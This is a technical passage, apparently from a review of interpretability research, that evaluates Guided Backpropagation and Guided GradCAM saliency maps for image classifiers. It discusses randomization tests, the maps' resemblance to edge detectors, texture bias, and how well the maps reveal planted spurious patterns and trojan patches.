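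Two neighboring pixels in the same heatmap cell might have Guided Backpropagation scores of 0.8, on the edge of a stripe, and 0.1, on plain fur. If the cell's heatmap value is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog," the products are 0.72 and 0.09 for "cat" and 0.08 and 0.01 for "dog." Both pixels are multiplied by the same heatmap value, so the stripe is eight times as bright as the fur in both maps.

Guided GradCAM highlights the stripes of a tiger cat, which Selvaraju and colleagues call important for predicting that kind of cat. This highlighting shows only that the region containing the stripes counts toward "tiger cat." The stripes themselves may well be important, but the highlighting isn't evidence of it. The same stripes appear in the Guided Backpropagation map for "boxer," the dog in the photograph, and the GradCAM heatmap is too coarse to single them out.

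A finer heatmap would help, but GradCAM doesn't work well in the lower layers, where the feature maps have more cells. Rebuffi and colleagues describe it as failing everywhere except at the last convolutional layer. The version with absolute values gives clear maps in the lower layers, but only because they show the image's edges. The maps for the two classes have a correlation of 0.94 to 0.99 there.

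The two factors of Guided GradCAM should also respond differently to randomization. The next table combines Nie and colleagues' findings for Guided Backpropagation on VGG-16 with what the GradCAM formula implies.

| Random layers | GradCAM heatmap | Guided Backpropagation map | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dense layers | Same feature maps, new weights for them | Almost the same | Same detail, different regions bright |
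| All dense layers and the top two convolutions | New feature maps and new weights | Almost the same | Same detail, different regions bright |
| First convolution only | New feature maps and new weights | Blurry | Blurry detail, different regions bright |
| All | New feature maps and new weights | Fine detail of the whole photograph | Detail of the photograph in arbitrary regions |

When the dense layers are random, GradCAM's weights for the feature maps are about as likely to be negative as positive. The final ReLU sets every cell with a negative total to zero, so parts of the product of the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps should disappear, and occasionally perhaps all of it. This is a much larger change than Guided Backpropagation shows on its own.

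Similarity scores can understate this change. The enlarged heatmap varies little across the small windows in which Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM. Randomizing the dense layers therefore roughly multiplies each window of the map by some factor $s$. This leaves the pattern within the window intact and affects only its brightness and contrast. If we ignore the small constants that keep SSIM from dividing by zero, the score is

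$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \left(\frac{2s}{1+s^2}\right)^2.$$

A window that loses a fifth of its strength still scores 0.95, and one that loses half scores 0.64. Where both maps are nearly zero, the constants dominate and the score is close to 1 however much the heatmap changes. A Guided GradCAM map with a large empty background could therefore get a high average even if the bright regions had moved. Scoring the heatmap and the Guided Backpropagation map separately would avoid this problem.

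Even the class-specific factor is only loosely tied to the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and the dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but the GradCAM heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog. They count this as robustness to adversarial noise, whereas Nie and colleagues treat similar stability in the panda test as a defect of Guided Backpropagation. The tests differ, though, because Selvaraju and colleagues kept "boxer" as the target class and Nie and colleagues switched from "panda" to "busby." The "boxer" heatmap at least marks the right object, but it does not show that the network now gives "boxer" almost no probability.

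## The comparison with edge detectors

A Guided Backpropagation map outlines the objects in a photograph, and the outlines barely depend on which class the map explains. Edge detectors also outline objects, without a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues used this comparison to interpret their randomization tests.

The simplest edge detector subtracts the value of each pixel's left neighbor from the pixel's own value. In a row of pixels with the values (1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3), the differences are 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0, so only the step from 1 to 3 shows up. The Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, takes similar differences over 3-by-3 neighborhoods. Both use fixed weights, not trained ones, so their output depends only on the image.

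### Maps next to edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector with the saliency maps of a trained Inception v3 for three photographs, both side by side and with SSIM and HOG similarity scores. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector's output, and they had also changed the least in the randomization tests.

Some of the SSIM similarity may reflect only how clean the maps are. A clean map and an edge detector's output are both close to zero over a plain sky, which raises their score, while noise lowers a gradient map's score. Scoring the edge detector's output against an untrained network's map would have helped put these numbers in context.

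Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, which set everything except the edges to zero, and made new maps from the result. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones. The team concludes that saliency methods mostly use the edges of an image. But if the network itself recognizes objects by their edges, even a perfect map should stay about the same when the rest of the image is removed. The network's class scores for the altered photograph would help to show whether it relies on edges. If the score for "bird" collapsed and the map still showed a crisp bird, the map would be missing something that the network needs.

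These comparisons predate the correction of the Guided Backpropagation code, and it is unclear whether the bug affected them. However, Nie and colleagues got a similar result with a different network. They compared Guided Backpropagation maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of the left-neighbor filter for three photographs. The two looked very similar at first glance, but the filter marked every left-to-right change in brightness, while Guided Backpropagation left out some patches of background.

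A fixed filter responds equally to equally sharp edges in the background and on the main object. Guided Backpropagation leaves out background edges, so it must use something besides differences in brightness. In Nie and colleagues' experiments with partly trained networks, the trained convolutional layers removed the background.

### A network with a single filter

Adebayo and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for the resemblance. They considered a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grayscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $w_{km}$ be the filter's weights, with $k$ and $m$ running from −1 to 1, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it isn't. Away from the border, the derivative of the output $l$ with respect to a pixel is

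$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i-k,\,j-m}\; w_{km}.$$

For a given filter, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units covering it are active, not directly on the pixel's brightness, so the map can contain at most $2^9 = 512$ different values. In a region of uniform brightness, the filter's response is the same everywhere, so the units are either all active or all inactive and the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some units may be active and others inactive, so the gradient can change from one pixel to the next.

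Applying a filter with the weights (−1, 0, 0.5) to the row of pixels (1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3) shows this. Each unit multiplies the pixel to its left by −1 and the pixel to its right by 0.5, then adds the results. The pixels at the ends have only one neighbor, so no unit is centered on them.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
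| Filter response | – | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | – |
| Active | – | no | yes | yes | no | – |
| Gradient map | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the two units at the step are active. The unit at pixel 3 adds −1 to the map at pixel 2 and 0.5 at pixel 4, and the unit at pixel 4 adds −1 at pixel 3 and 0.5 at pixel 5. The map is therefore zero except around the step.

The ReLU makes the edge visible. Without it, every unit would contribute, and in a longer row every pixel away from the ends would have the same gradient, −1 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.5, whether or not it was near a step.

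Even in this tiny network, the map depends on the weights as well as the image, because the weights determine which edges appear. With this filter, a unit is active only if its right neighbor is more than twice as bright as its left neighbor. Neither a step up from 2 to 3 nor a step down from 3 to 1 would appear in the map. With the mirror-image filter, (0.5, 0, −1), no unit responds to the row in the table, so the whole map is zero. The derivation shows that the map is constant where the image is flat, but not that it marks every edge.

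### Why the derivation doesn't separate the two methods

In this network, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient give the same map. The output is an unweighted sum of the units' responses, so if an active unit's response rises by 1, the output also rises by 1. Every unit therefore receives a gradient of 1 from above, and Guided Backpropagation has no negative values to delete.

In deep networks, randomizing the upper layers changes the gradient map but leaves the Guided Backpropagation map almost the same. A derivation that applies equally to both methods cannot explain this difference.

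The two maps differ once an active unit receives a negative value from above. Suppose the units at pixels 3 and 4 receive 1 and −1:

| Values from above | Gradient map | Guided Backpropagation map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0, −1, −1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, −1, −1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1 and −1 | (0, −1, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 0) | (0, −1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0) |

Unequal values passed back from the layer above also affect flat regions. A filter with the weights (−0.5, 0, 1) is active wherever the image is flat and not black. If the units there receive different values, the gradient varies from pixel to pixel even though the image doesn't. A dense layer with random weights passes back unequal values, so the gradient map of a random network can be noise instead of outlines.

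For deeper networks, Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps a similar principle applies." Nie and colleagues' theory of input recovery more directly explains the maps that Guided Backpropagation produces with random weights. The recovered image has about the same brightness in every neighborhood, so its contours stand out.

### Resemblance and its limits

Guided Backpropagation's maps look like edges, but this resemblance alone does not establish how the method computes them or what the model relies on. A skeptic may conclude from it that the method does not use the model, while a user who trusts the maps may conclude that the model relies on edges.

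The resemblance between Guided Backpropagation maps and edge detector output is well supported. Two groups found it in different classifiers, and Padmanabhan and colleagues found it in an object detector. Integrated Gradients also showed it on the same detector, and the plain gradient marks edges in the one-filter network, so the resemblance is not unique to Guided Backpropagation.

The resemblance is also a reason not to trust a map just because it looks convincing. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector can highlight exactly the features that seem relevant to a prediction. A viewer who expects an explanation is likely to accept the outline of a bird as the reason for the label "bird," even if no model was involved.

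### The edge filters are learned

The skeptic's conclusion is wrong for the lower layers, because the corrected randomization results show that the map depends on their weights. The form of those weights also helps explain why the maps look like edges. Nie and colleagues liken the trained first-layer filters to Gabor filters, which are small patterns of alternating light and dark stripes that respond to edges. Guided Backpropagation ends by adding up copies of these filters, so its map consists of small edge patterns that the network learned in training. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that the map blurred when they randomized only the first layer of VGG-16.

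Adebayo and colleagues suggest that some saliency methods amount to "unsupervised image processing techniques," such as edge detection or segmentation. This description fits Guided Backpropagation better without the word "unsupervised," because the filters come from training on labeled photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi used maps of this kind to cut out objects even when the network had no class for them, which is more like segmentation than explaining a label. Sixt and colleagues similarly conclude that many methods with a modified backward pass tend to highlight low-level features.

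Guided Backpropagation maps depend on learned filters, but they may still reveal little about a particular model. Networks trained on different photographs tend to learn similar edge filters in the first layer. If two networks share these filters but use them to make different decisions, a map that depends mainly on the filters would not show that difference.

### Do the networks rely on edges?

A map of edges could still be a good explanation if the network made its decisions from those edges. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. They used style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two conflicted. One showed the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then counted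 the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

If a network classifies the image as "elephant" because of the skin, a map that outlines the cat is misleading. The networks also did much worse than people on photographs reduced to edges. Geirhos and colleagues warn that this might instead be because networks often do badly on types of image that were not in their training data.

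The results are stronger evidence against networks relying on an object's outline than against their relying on edges in general. The wrinkles in an elephant's skin are also sharp changes in brightness, and Guided Backpropagation maps can show them, as Itazuri and colleagues' maps of a standard ResNet-50 showed such detail. So the map for a network that relies on texture might still be partly accurate if it emphasizes the skin rather than the outline.

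Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding itself. They argue that the repainted images favored texture because the texture covered the background as well as the object and brought along contours from its original picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They weakened texture by smoothing the image with a filter that keeps strong edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces.

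| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 grid shuffled | 6-by-6 grid shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| Humans | 98% | 97% | 76% |

The finer shuffling hurt the standard network's performance most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. This makes it more plausible that edges matter to the network. But by their measures, almost the same smoothing left about half of the texture in 800 ImageNet photographs, so the 80% may overstate how well the network performs without texture.

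In the shuffling experiment, each piece of the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, and the edges inside it survive the shuffling. The network therefore lost most of its accuracy while most of the edges were still in the picture. It depended on their arrangement, although the new edges between the pieces may have caused some of the loss. A map that marks individual edges doesn't show which combinations of them the network used.

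A network may respond to shape without basing its decision on it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) separately measures how much shape information a network represents and how much that information contributes to its classifications. The distinction matters for Guided Backpropagation because an edge can activate units in the lower layers and appear in the map without having much effect on the class score.

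Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, built a task that cannot be solved by finding outlines alone. Each picture contains a gray circle on a black background, with small squares scattered over it as noise. The class depends on the circle's brightness, and class 0, for example, covers the levels 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240. Their larger network classified 98.2% of the test pictures correctly. It reached 97.6% when they trained and tested it on pictures with scrambled pixels, which removed the outlines.

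Because Guided Backpropagation tends to emphasize edges whether or not they matter, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy modified it to measure the effect of typical patch patterns instead of single pixels. On many test pictures, the new maps indicated that the network used the circle's brightness as well as its shape, and in a successful example they marked the inside of the circle. The modified method still deletes negative contributions, so deleting them doesn't by itself limit a map to edges. However, the task isn't clear evidence that the ordinary maps are wrong. On a black background, the change in brightness at the circle's rim equals the circle's brightness, so a network could find the class from pixels near the rim.

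Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used the Sobel filter as a control on natural photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained a ResNet-50 on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy it lost. A good ranking should cause a large loss. On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food pictures, Guided Backpropagation did no better than the Sobel filter, and sometimes worse. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients didn't beat the Sobel filter either, so the resemblance to edges can't be the only reason for Guided Backpropagation's poor result.

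The answer also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on aerial and medical images. Smoothing away texture hurt the aerial networks much more than networks for everyday photographs. Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy without color. An outline of a skin lesion, for example, would not show that the lesion's color had determined the diagnosis.

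### The architecture as a defense

One could defend such maps even if they didn't depend on any of the weights, because a network's architecture also affects what it computes. Adebayo and colleagues discuss this possibility, citing evidence that networks with random weights already provide useful representations for classification. In other work, a randomly initialized network trained on a single image could remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. A map that doesn't depend on the weights might therefore still convey the bias built into the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues would accept such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

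The maps contain some information about the architecture, since the random networks of Nie and colleagues produced a recognizable cat only when they were convolutional. But a recognizable cat also requires the backward ReLU, which is part of Guided Backpropagation and plays no role in the network's predictions, so the maps don't reflect the network's built-in bias alone.

Networks with the same architecture can also make decisions in very different ways. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, its share of shape decisions was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A map that reflected only the architecture would be the same for both networks. It would also not help diagnose a fault that came from the training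 pictures, such as that of the classifier that told doctors from nurses by their faces and hairstyles.

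## Models trained on different labels or tasks

Two networks with the same architecture can learn very different things from different training data. If Guided Backpropagation maps reflect what a network has learned, they should differ between these networks. Weight randomization is a different test because a network with random weights has no learned decision for a map to explain.

Two trained networks both make real decisions and tend to have similar edge filters in the first layer, so a difference between their maps is more likely to come from the features each has learned to use. An experimenter can also choose tasks for which the correct map is known in advance. For example, if one network has to name a digit and another a shape drawn next to it, a correct map marks the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

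The maps also have to differ in the right place, because even two networks trained for the same task on the same X-rays can give quite different maps, as Arun and colleagues found.

### Shuffled labels

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8. They continued training until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The labels were unrelated to the pictures, so the networks could only memorize them and did no better than chance on new images.

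The team then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels, using the same test images. They gave CT scans as an example. If a map stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the GradCAM heatmaps broke up into more separate patches. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but the map of a handwritten zero for the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores over most of the digit. A viewer who saw only this map would probably have found it plausible. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also kept the shape of the digit, although many of their scores changed sign.

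The paper's general conclusion that some saliency methods don't depend on the training data goes further than this result supports, at least for Guided Backpropagation. The experiment was also done before the code was corrected.

It isn't obvious what a correct map would look like for a network that has memorized its labels. The test image is a white zero on a black background. Whatever class the network chooses, its choice depends mostly on the strokes, because nearly everything else is the same black in every picture. A correct map could therefore mark most of the digit for both networks and differ only in which strokes count for or against the chosen class. The Guided Backpropagation map still marked the digit, but this is only weak evidence against the method.

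### When both maps should mark the same object

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises a similar objection to weight randomization. If an image contains a single centered object, a trained network should rely on that object, but a random network may also respond mostly to it. Both maps could then be correct, and their similarity would not be evidence for or against the method. Yona and Greenfeld consider handwritten digits the extreme case and suspect that ImageNet photographs have the same problem, because many show one centered object.

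They express the objection as a causal graph. The task $T$ determines which images $X$ occur and what the trained network learns. The image and the choice between a trained and a random network then determine the map $S$. Yona and Greenfeld define the effect of training on the map of an image $x$ as

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x),$$

where $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random network. The sum runs over all tasks in which the image could occur. For example, the same handwritten 7 could occur in a task about naming digits or in a task about spotting damaged ones. The 2018 test used only the natural task for each collection of images, which is one term of this sum.

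Yona and Greenfeld call the influence of the task "confounding," which doesn't quite fit because a randomization test gives both networks the same image, so the choice of image can't distort the comparison. Their point is that results for one task may not generalize to others. Training might hardly change the map for one task and change it a lot for another, so a lack of change on one task doesn't show that the method ignores the model. Averaging over tasks could also hide an effect. If training raises a pixel's score by 0.4 for one task and lowers it by 0.4 for another, and both tasks are equally likely, the average change is zero. It is safer to look at each task separately, as Yona and Greenfeld do in their experiments.

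The objection explains only part of the randomization results. Gradient maps changed more than Guided Backpropagation maps on the same images and networks, so the choice of images can't explain the difference. The objection also applies better to digits than to photographs, which usually have a background that a random network's map keeps and a trained network's map partly drops.

### Three tasks with a known answer

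Yona and Greenfeld designed three tasks in which a trained network has to use a particular part of the image.

| Images | Task | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, half of them with the lower half deleted | Decide whether part of the digit is missing | Perfect |
| Digits with an added rectangle, an added empty circle or no addition | Name the digit (one network) or the addition (another network) | 0.99 for each |
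| Pairs of small ImageNet photographs | Name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other | About 0.77 |

For the half-deleted digits, Yona and Greenfeld made Guided Backpropagation maps of complete digits with the trained network and with a random one, and the two maps clearly differed. They contrast this with ordinary digit recognition, for which they accept the 2018 finding that training makes almost no difference to the map. That finding came from the faulty code, so the contrast between the two tasks may be smaller than they thought.

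The digits with added shapes are a better test because two trained networks with the same architecture receive the same image. In the examples, the Guided Backpropagation map marked the digit for the network that classified digits and the shape for the network that classified shapes. The plain gradient did the same. The random network's maps looked different from those of both trained networks.

For the photographs, Yona and Greenfeld chose five classes that determined the label, including espresso and banana, and five that didn't, including baboon and payphone. Each picture combined one photograph from each group in random positions. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 on these pictures, and it reached an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.2 expected from guessing among five classes. In an example with an espresso and a baboon, the fine-tuned model's Guided Backpropagation map had positive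 scores only on the espresso. The maps from the pretrained ResNet18 before fine-tuning, and from one with random weights, had positive scores on both.

The ResNet18 could already recognize objects before the extra training, so the change in the map probably came from learning to ignore the second group of classes.

These examples show that Guided Backpropagation is not only an edge detector, which would outline the baboon as well as the espresso and give the same output for every network. The map can depend on what a network has learned, and it can mark the right object when the picture also contains a wrong one. Itazuri and colleagues' comparison of standard and robust networks supports the same conclusion.

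However, Yona and Greenfeld show only example maps and report no scores over many images, so it is unclear how often the maps mark the wrong object. The ResNet18 also misclassified almost a quarter of its test images. Yona and Greenfeld made the maps for the true label, and it would help to know what the maps look like when the network chose a different label.

The experiments also compare whole networks, so they don't show that the upper layers affect the maps. The network that classifies shapes has its own convolutional layers, which may have learned to respond to rectangles and circles but hardly at all to digits. Guided Backpropagation could then highlight the shape even if its maps didn't depend on anything above those layers.

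A stricter test would be to train a single network on both tasks, with shared convolutional layers and a separate output layer for each task. The choice of class barely changes a Guided Backpropagation map, so the maps for the digit output and the shape output would probably be almost the same, in which case at least one of them would be wrong. The plain gradient would be more likely to differ between the two outputs.

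Yona and Greenfeld still hold that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for finding the model's faults. But Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both pass their version of the test, so they see no reason to prefer the gradient based on it. They add that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

### One picture, networks trained on different data

In a 2020 study of debugging, Adebayo and colleagues made maps for 190 pictures of clothing with a network trained on clothing, then made maps for the same pictures with networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The ImageNet network was a VGG-16, and the other three shared one architecture. The table shows how similar the other networks' maps were to those from the clothing network.

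| Training images of the other network | Guided Backpropagation, SSIM | Gradient, SSIM | Guided Backpropagation, rank correlation | Gradient, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

For Guided Backpropagation, SSIM is about 0.8 in every row, probably partly because of the large black areas in the clothing pictures. The rank correlation varies much more. The network for birds and dogs differs from the clothing network only in its weights, but their maps order the pixels in almost unrelated ways, which is further evidence that the map depends on training.

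For Guided Backpropagation, the rank correlation between the clothing network's maps and the digit network's maps was 0.51, the highest of the 15 methods compared. A network trained only on digits therefore produces a map of a shirt that has much in common with the clothing network's map.

### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

The same study tested whether maps would reveal faults deliberately introduced into networks. One fault was a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that correlates with the label but is irrelevant to the task. Adebayo and colleagues placed cutouts of birds in front of a sky and cutouts of dogs in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the corresponding animal, so it clearly relied on the backgrounds.

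A correct map should therefore mark the background. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on 190 images, using SSIM to compare each method's maps with an ideal map. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.58, the gradient 0.62 and Integrated Gradients 0.70 when the ideal map marked the whole background and none of the animal. The scores were 0.82, 0.83 and 0.85 respectively when the ideal map was weighted by the method's own map of the empty background. They conclude that the methods can identify this fault.

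The higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem. An edge detector would also score well on the weighted measure, because it marks the same bamboo stalks whether or not a dog stands in front of them. The scores also cover only the faulty network. Comparing it with a network that ignored the background would show how much of the marking came from the fault.

The team also tested whether the maps could reveal wrong labels. They flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabeled picture's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods, so none of them clearly revealed the error. Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies here too. A network that has learned to classify a particular dog as a bird may still use the dog to do so, and a correct map could therefore look much the same.

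In the user study with 54 people, the planted fault was a fixed background for each dog breed, such as a canyon for beagles. Participants rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Map shown | Sound model, median | Model that relies on backgrounds, median | Model trained on random labels, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
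| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the background model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on random labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong.

### Hospital tags and false alarms

A method that marks a planted pattern is useful only if it doesn't also mark the pattern for networks that ignore it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested methods including Guided Backpropagation on networks that used such a pattern and networks that ignored it. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. In each collection, they added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images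 of one class.

They checked whether each network relied on the pattern by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the pattern, the network counted as faulty. If fewer than 10% switched for every pattern and class, it counted as sound. They trained five networks of each kind with different random starting weights.

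For the hospital tag, they then compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag:

| Images | Guided Backpropagation, faulty network | Guided Backpropagation, sound network | Gradient, faulty network | Gradient, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knees | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Measured by SSIM, Guided Backpropagation's maps for the faulty networks came closest to the ideal map in all three collections, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Adebayo and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier findings about the method. They also conclude that it is more prone to false alarms, because it scored highest for the sound networks too, and the tag should hardly appear in those networks' maps.

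Guided Backpropagation compares more favorably when judged by the gap between the faulty and sound networks' scores. Its scores were 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 higher for the faulty networks, compared with differences of 0.09, 0.09 and −0.05 for the gradient and 0.21, 0.06 and 0.02 for Integrated Gradients. By this rough measure, it distinguished the networks about as well as the other methods or better. Its high scores for both kinds of network may come partly from its clean maps, which match the empty parts of the ideal map. However, a user who sees only one map can't make this comparison and would probably suspect the tag whether or not the network was faulty.

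The user may also be unaware of the tag and look only at images without it. For such images, the Guided Backpropagation maps of faulty and sound networks had an SSIM of 0.64 to 0.75, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues take high similarity to mean that the maps are unlikely to help anyone notice the fault. The gradient's lower scores don't show that its maps would help, because noisy maps score low even when both networks are sound. A faulty network may also classify untagged images from ordinary features, in which case similar maps would be correct.

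None of the four methods handled the blurred background well. Their similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35, with Guided Backpropagation lowest on the hand X-rays and highest on the knees and dogs. A method that marks edges has little to show in a blurred background because blurring removes edges.

The team also ran a study with 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants were randomly assigned to receive either a warning about possible spurious patterns or no warning. SmoothGrad was the only saliency method in the study. Without a warning, participants didn't clearly reject the faulty models with any kind of explanation. With a warning, only those using a concept method did, giving a median rating of 2 out of 5. Such a method measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. With SmoothGrad, the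 median was 3 with or without a warning. Like the smaller study, this one doesn't show how people would do with Guided Backpropagation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the wider conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown spurious correlations.

### Planted patches and watermarks

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. For example, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog." They used four small picture patches as triggers and blurred their borders so the network wouldn't simply learn to react to a sharp edge. In a ResNet-50, the patches produced the intended wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time, so a correct map should mark them.

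They applied 16 methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. For 100 photographs with a patch, they measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true position, with an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient, beat it modestly on average. Neither Guided Backpropagation nor Guided GradCAM was among them.

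This is a poor result for two methods valued for their sharp detail, though the measure puts them at some disadvantage. The ideal map is a filled square, but Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight only the lines inside the patch. The coarse blocks of an occlusion map fit the square much better. However, the edge detector also marks only lines, so this disadvantage can't explain why Guided Backpropagation failed to beat it.

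In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, varying whether a translucent watermark on the pictures was related to the class. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of each did, so it gave no clue to the class. A third version had no watermarks.

The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. The probability that they ranked a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped indicating the class. A good map should therefore mark the watermark more strongly for these networks than for the others.

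Clark and colleagues tested DeconvNet, which shares Guided Backpropagation's backward ReLU, and four other methods, but not Guided Backpropagation. With all five, pixels in the watermarked area scored about twice the image's average when the watermark was present and about average when it was absent, whichever version of the training data the network had used. For DeconvNet, the watermark's presence explained 61% of the variation in these scores across the first two versions, while whether the watermark had indicated the class during training explained only 2%. An edge filter that used no network also gave higher scores to watermarked areas.

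A map can legitimately mark a watermark that gives no clue to the class. The network may use the watermark to correct the pixels underneath, and an unfamiliar watermark may disturb its prediction. But DeconvNet marked the watermark most strongly for the networks trained without it. A user who took a bright watermark as a sign of reliance would have suspected these networks most, although they could not have learned the shortcut. Guided Backpropagation might behave differently because it also blocks inactive units, but its high scores for sound networks in the hospital tag experiment suggest a similar problem.

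## Pixel-removal tests and objections to the randomization test

With planted watermarks and trojans, researchers know which pixels a map should mark. They don't know this for ordinary photographs, so they remove the pixels the map marks and measure how much the classifier's performance drops. Guided Backpropagation does well on one such test and badly on another. Researchers have also used the good result to argue against the randomization test.

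### Blurring the marked patches

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared saliency methods on both a removal test and cascading randomization. They used three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 validation images. For the removal test, they picked the 30 patches of each image, 8 or 15 pixels wide, with the highest average score in the saliency map. They replaced these one by one with the matching patches from a blurred copy of the image and recorded how far the network's softmax output fell. A better map should make the output fall faster.

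In the pixel-removal test, the model's output fell substantially faster with Guided Backpropagation than with the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Several forms of LRP also beat these three methods. Cascading randomization reversed the order, because the Guided Backpropagation maps changed much less than the gradient-based ones. Binder and colleagues present both results as curves, so they give no single figure for the size of the gap.

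The result for EfficientNet-B0 may be weak evidence about Guided Backpropagation, because the method acts on ReLUs and this network, like the EfficientDet detector, has none.

Blurring also favors maps that mark edges. It removes a patch's texture but keeps its average color, so it changes a patch containing a bird's eye but leaves plain sky looking the same. An edge detector might therefore do well on this test without using any network, but Binder and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. Their result is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation finds patches whose detail matters to the network, but weaker evidence that it uses the network to find them.

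### Deleting pixels and retraining

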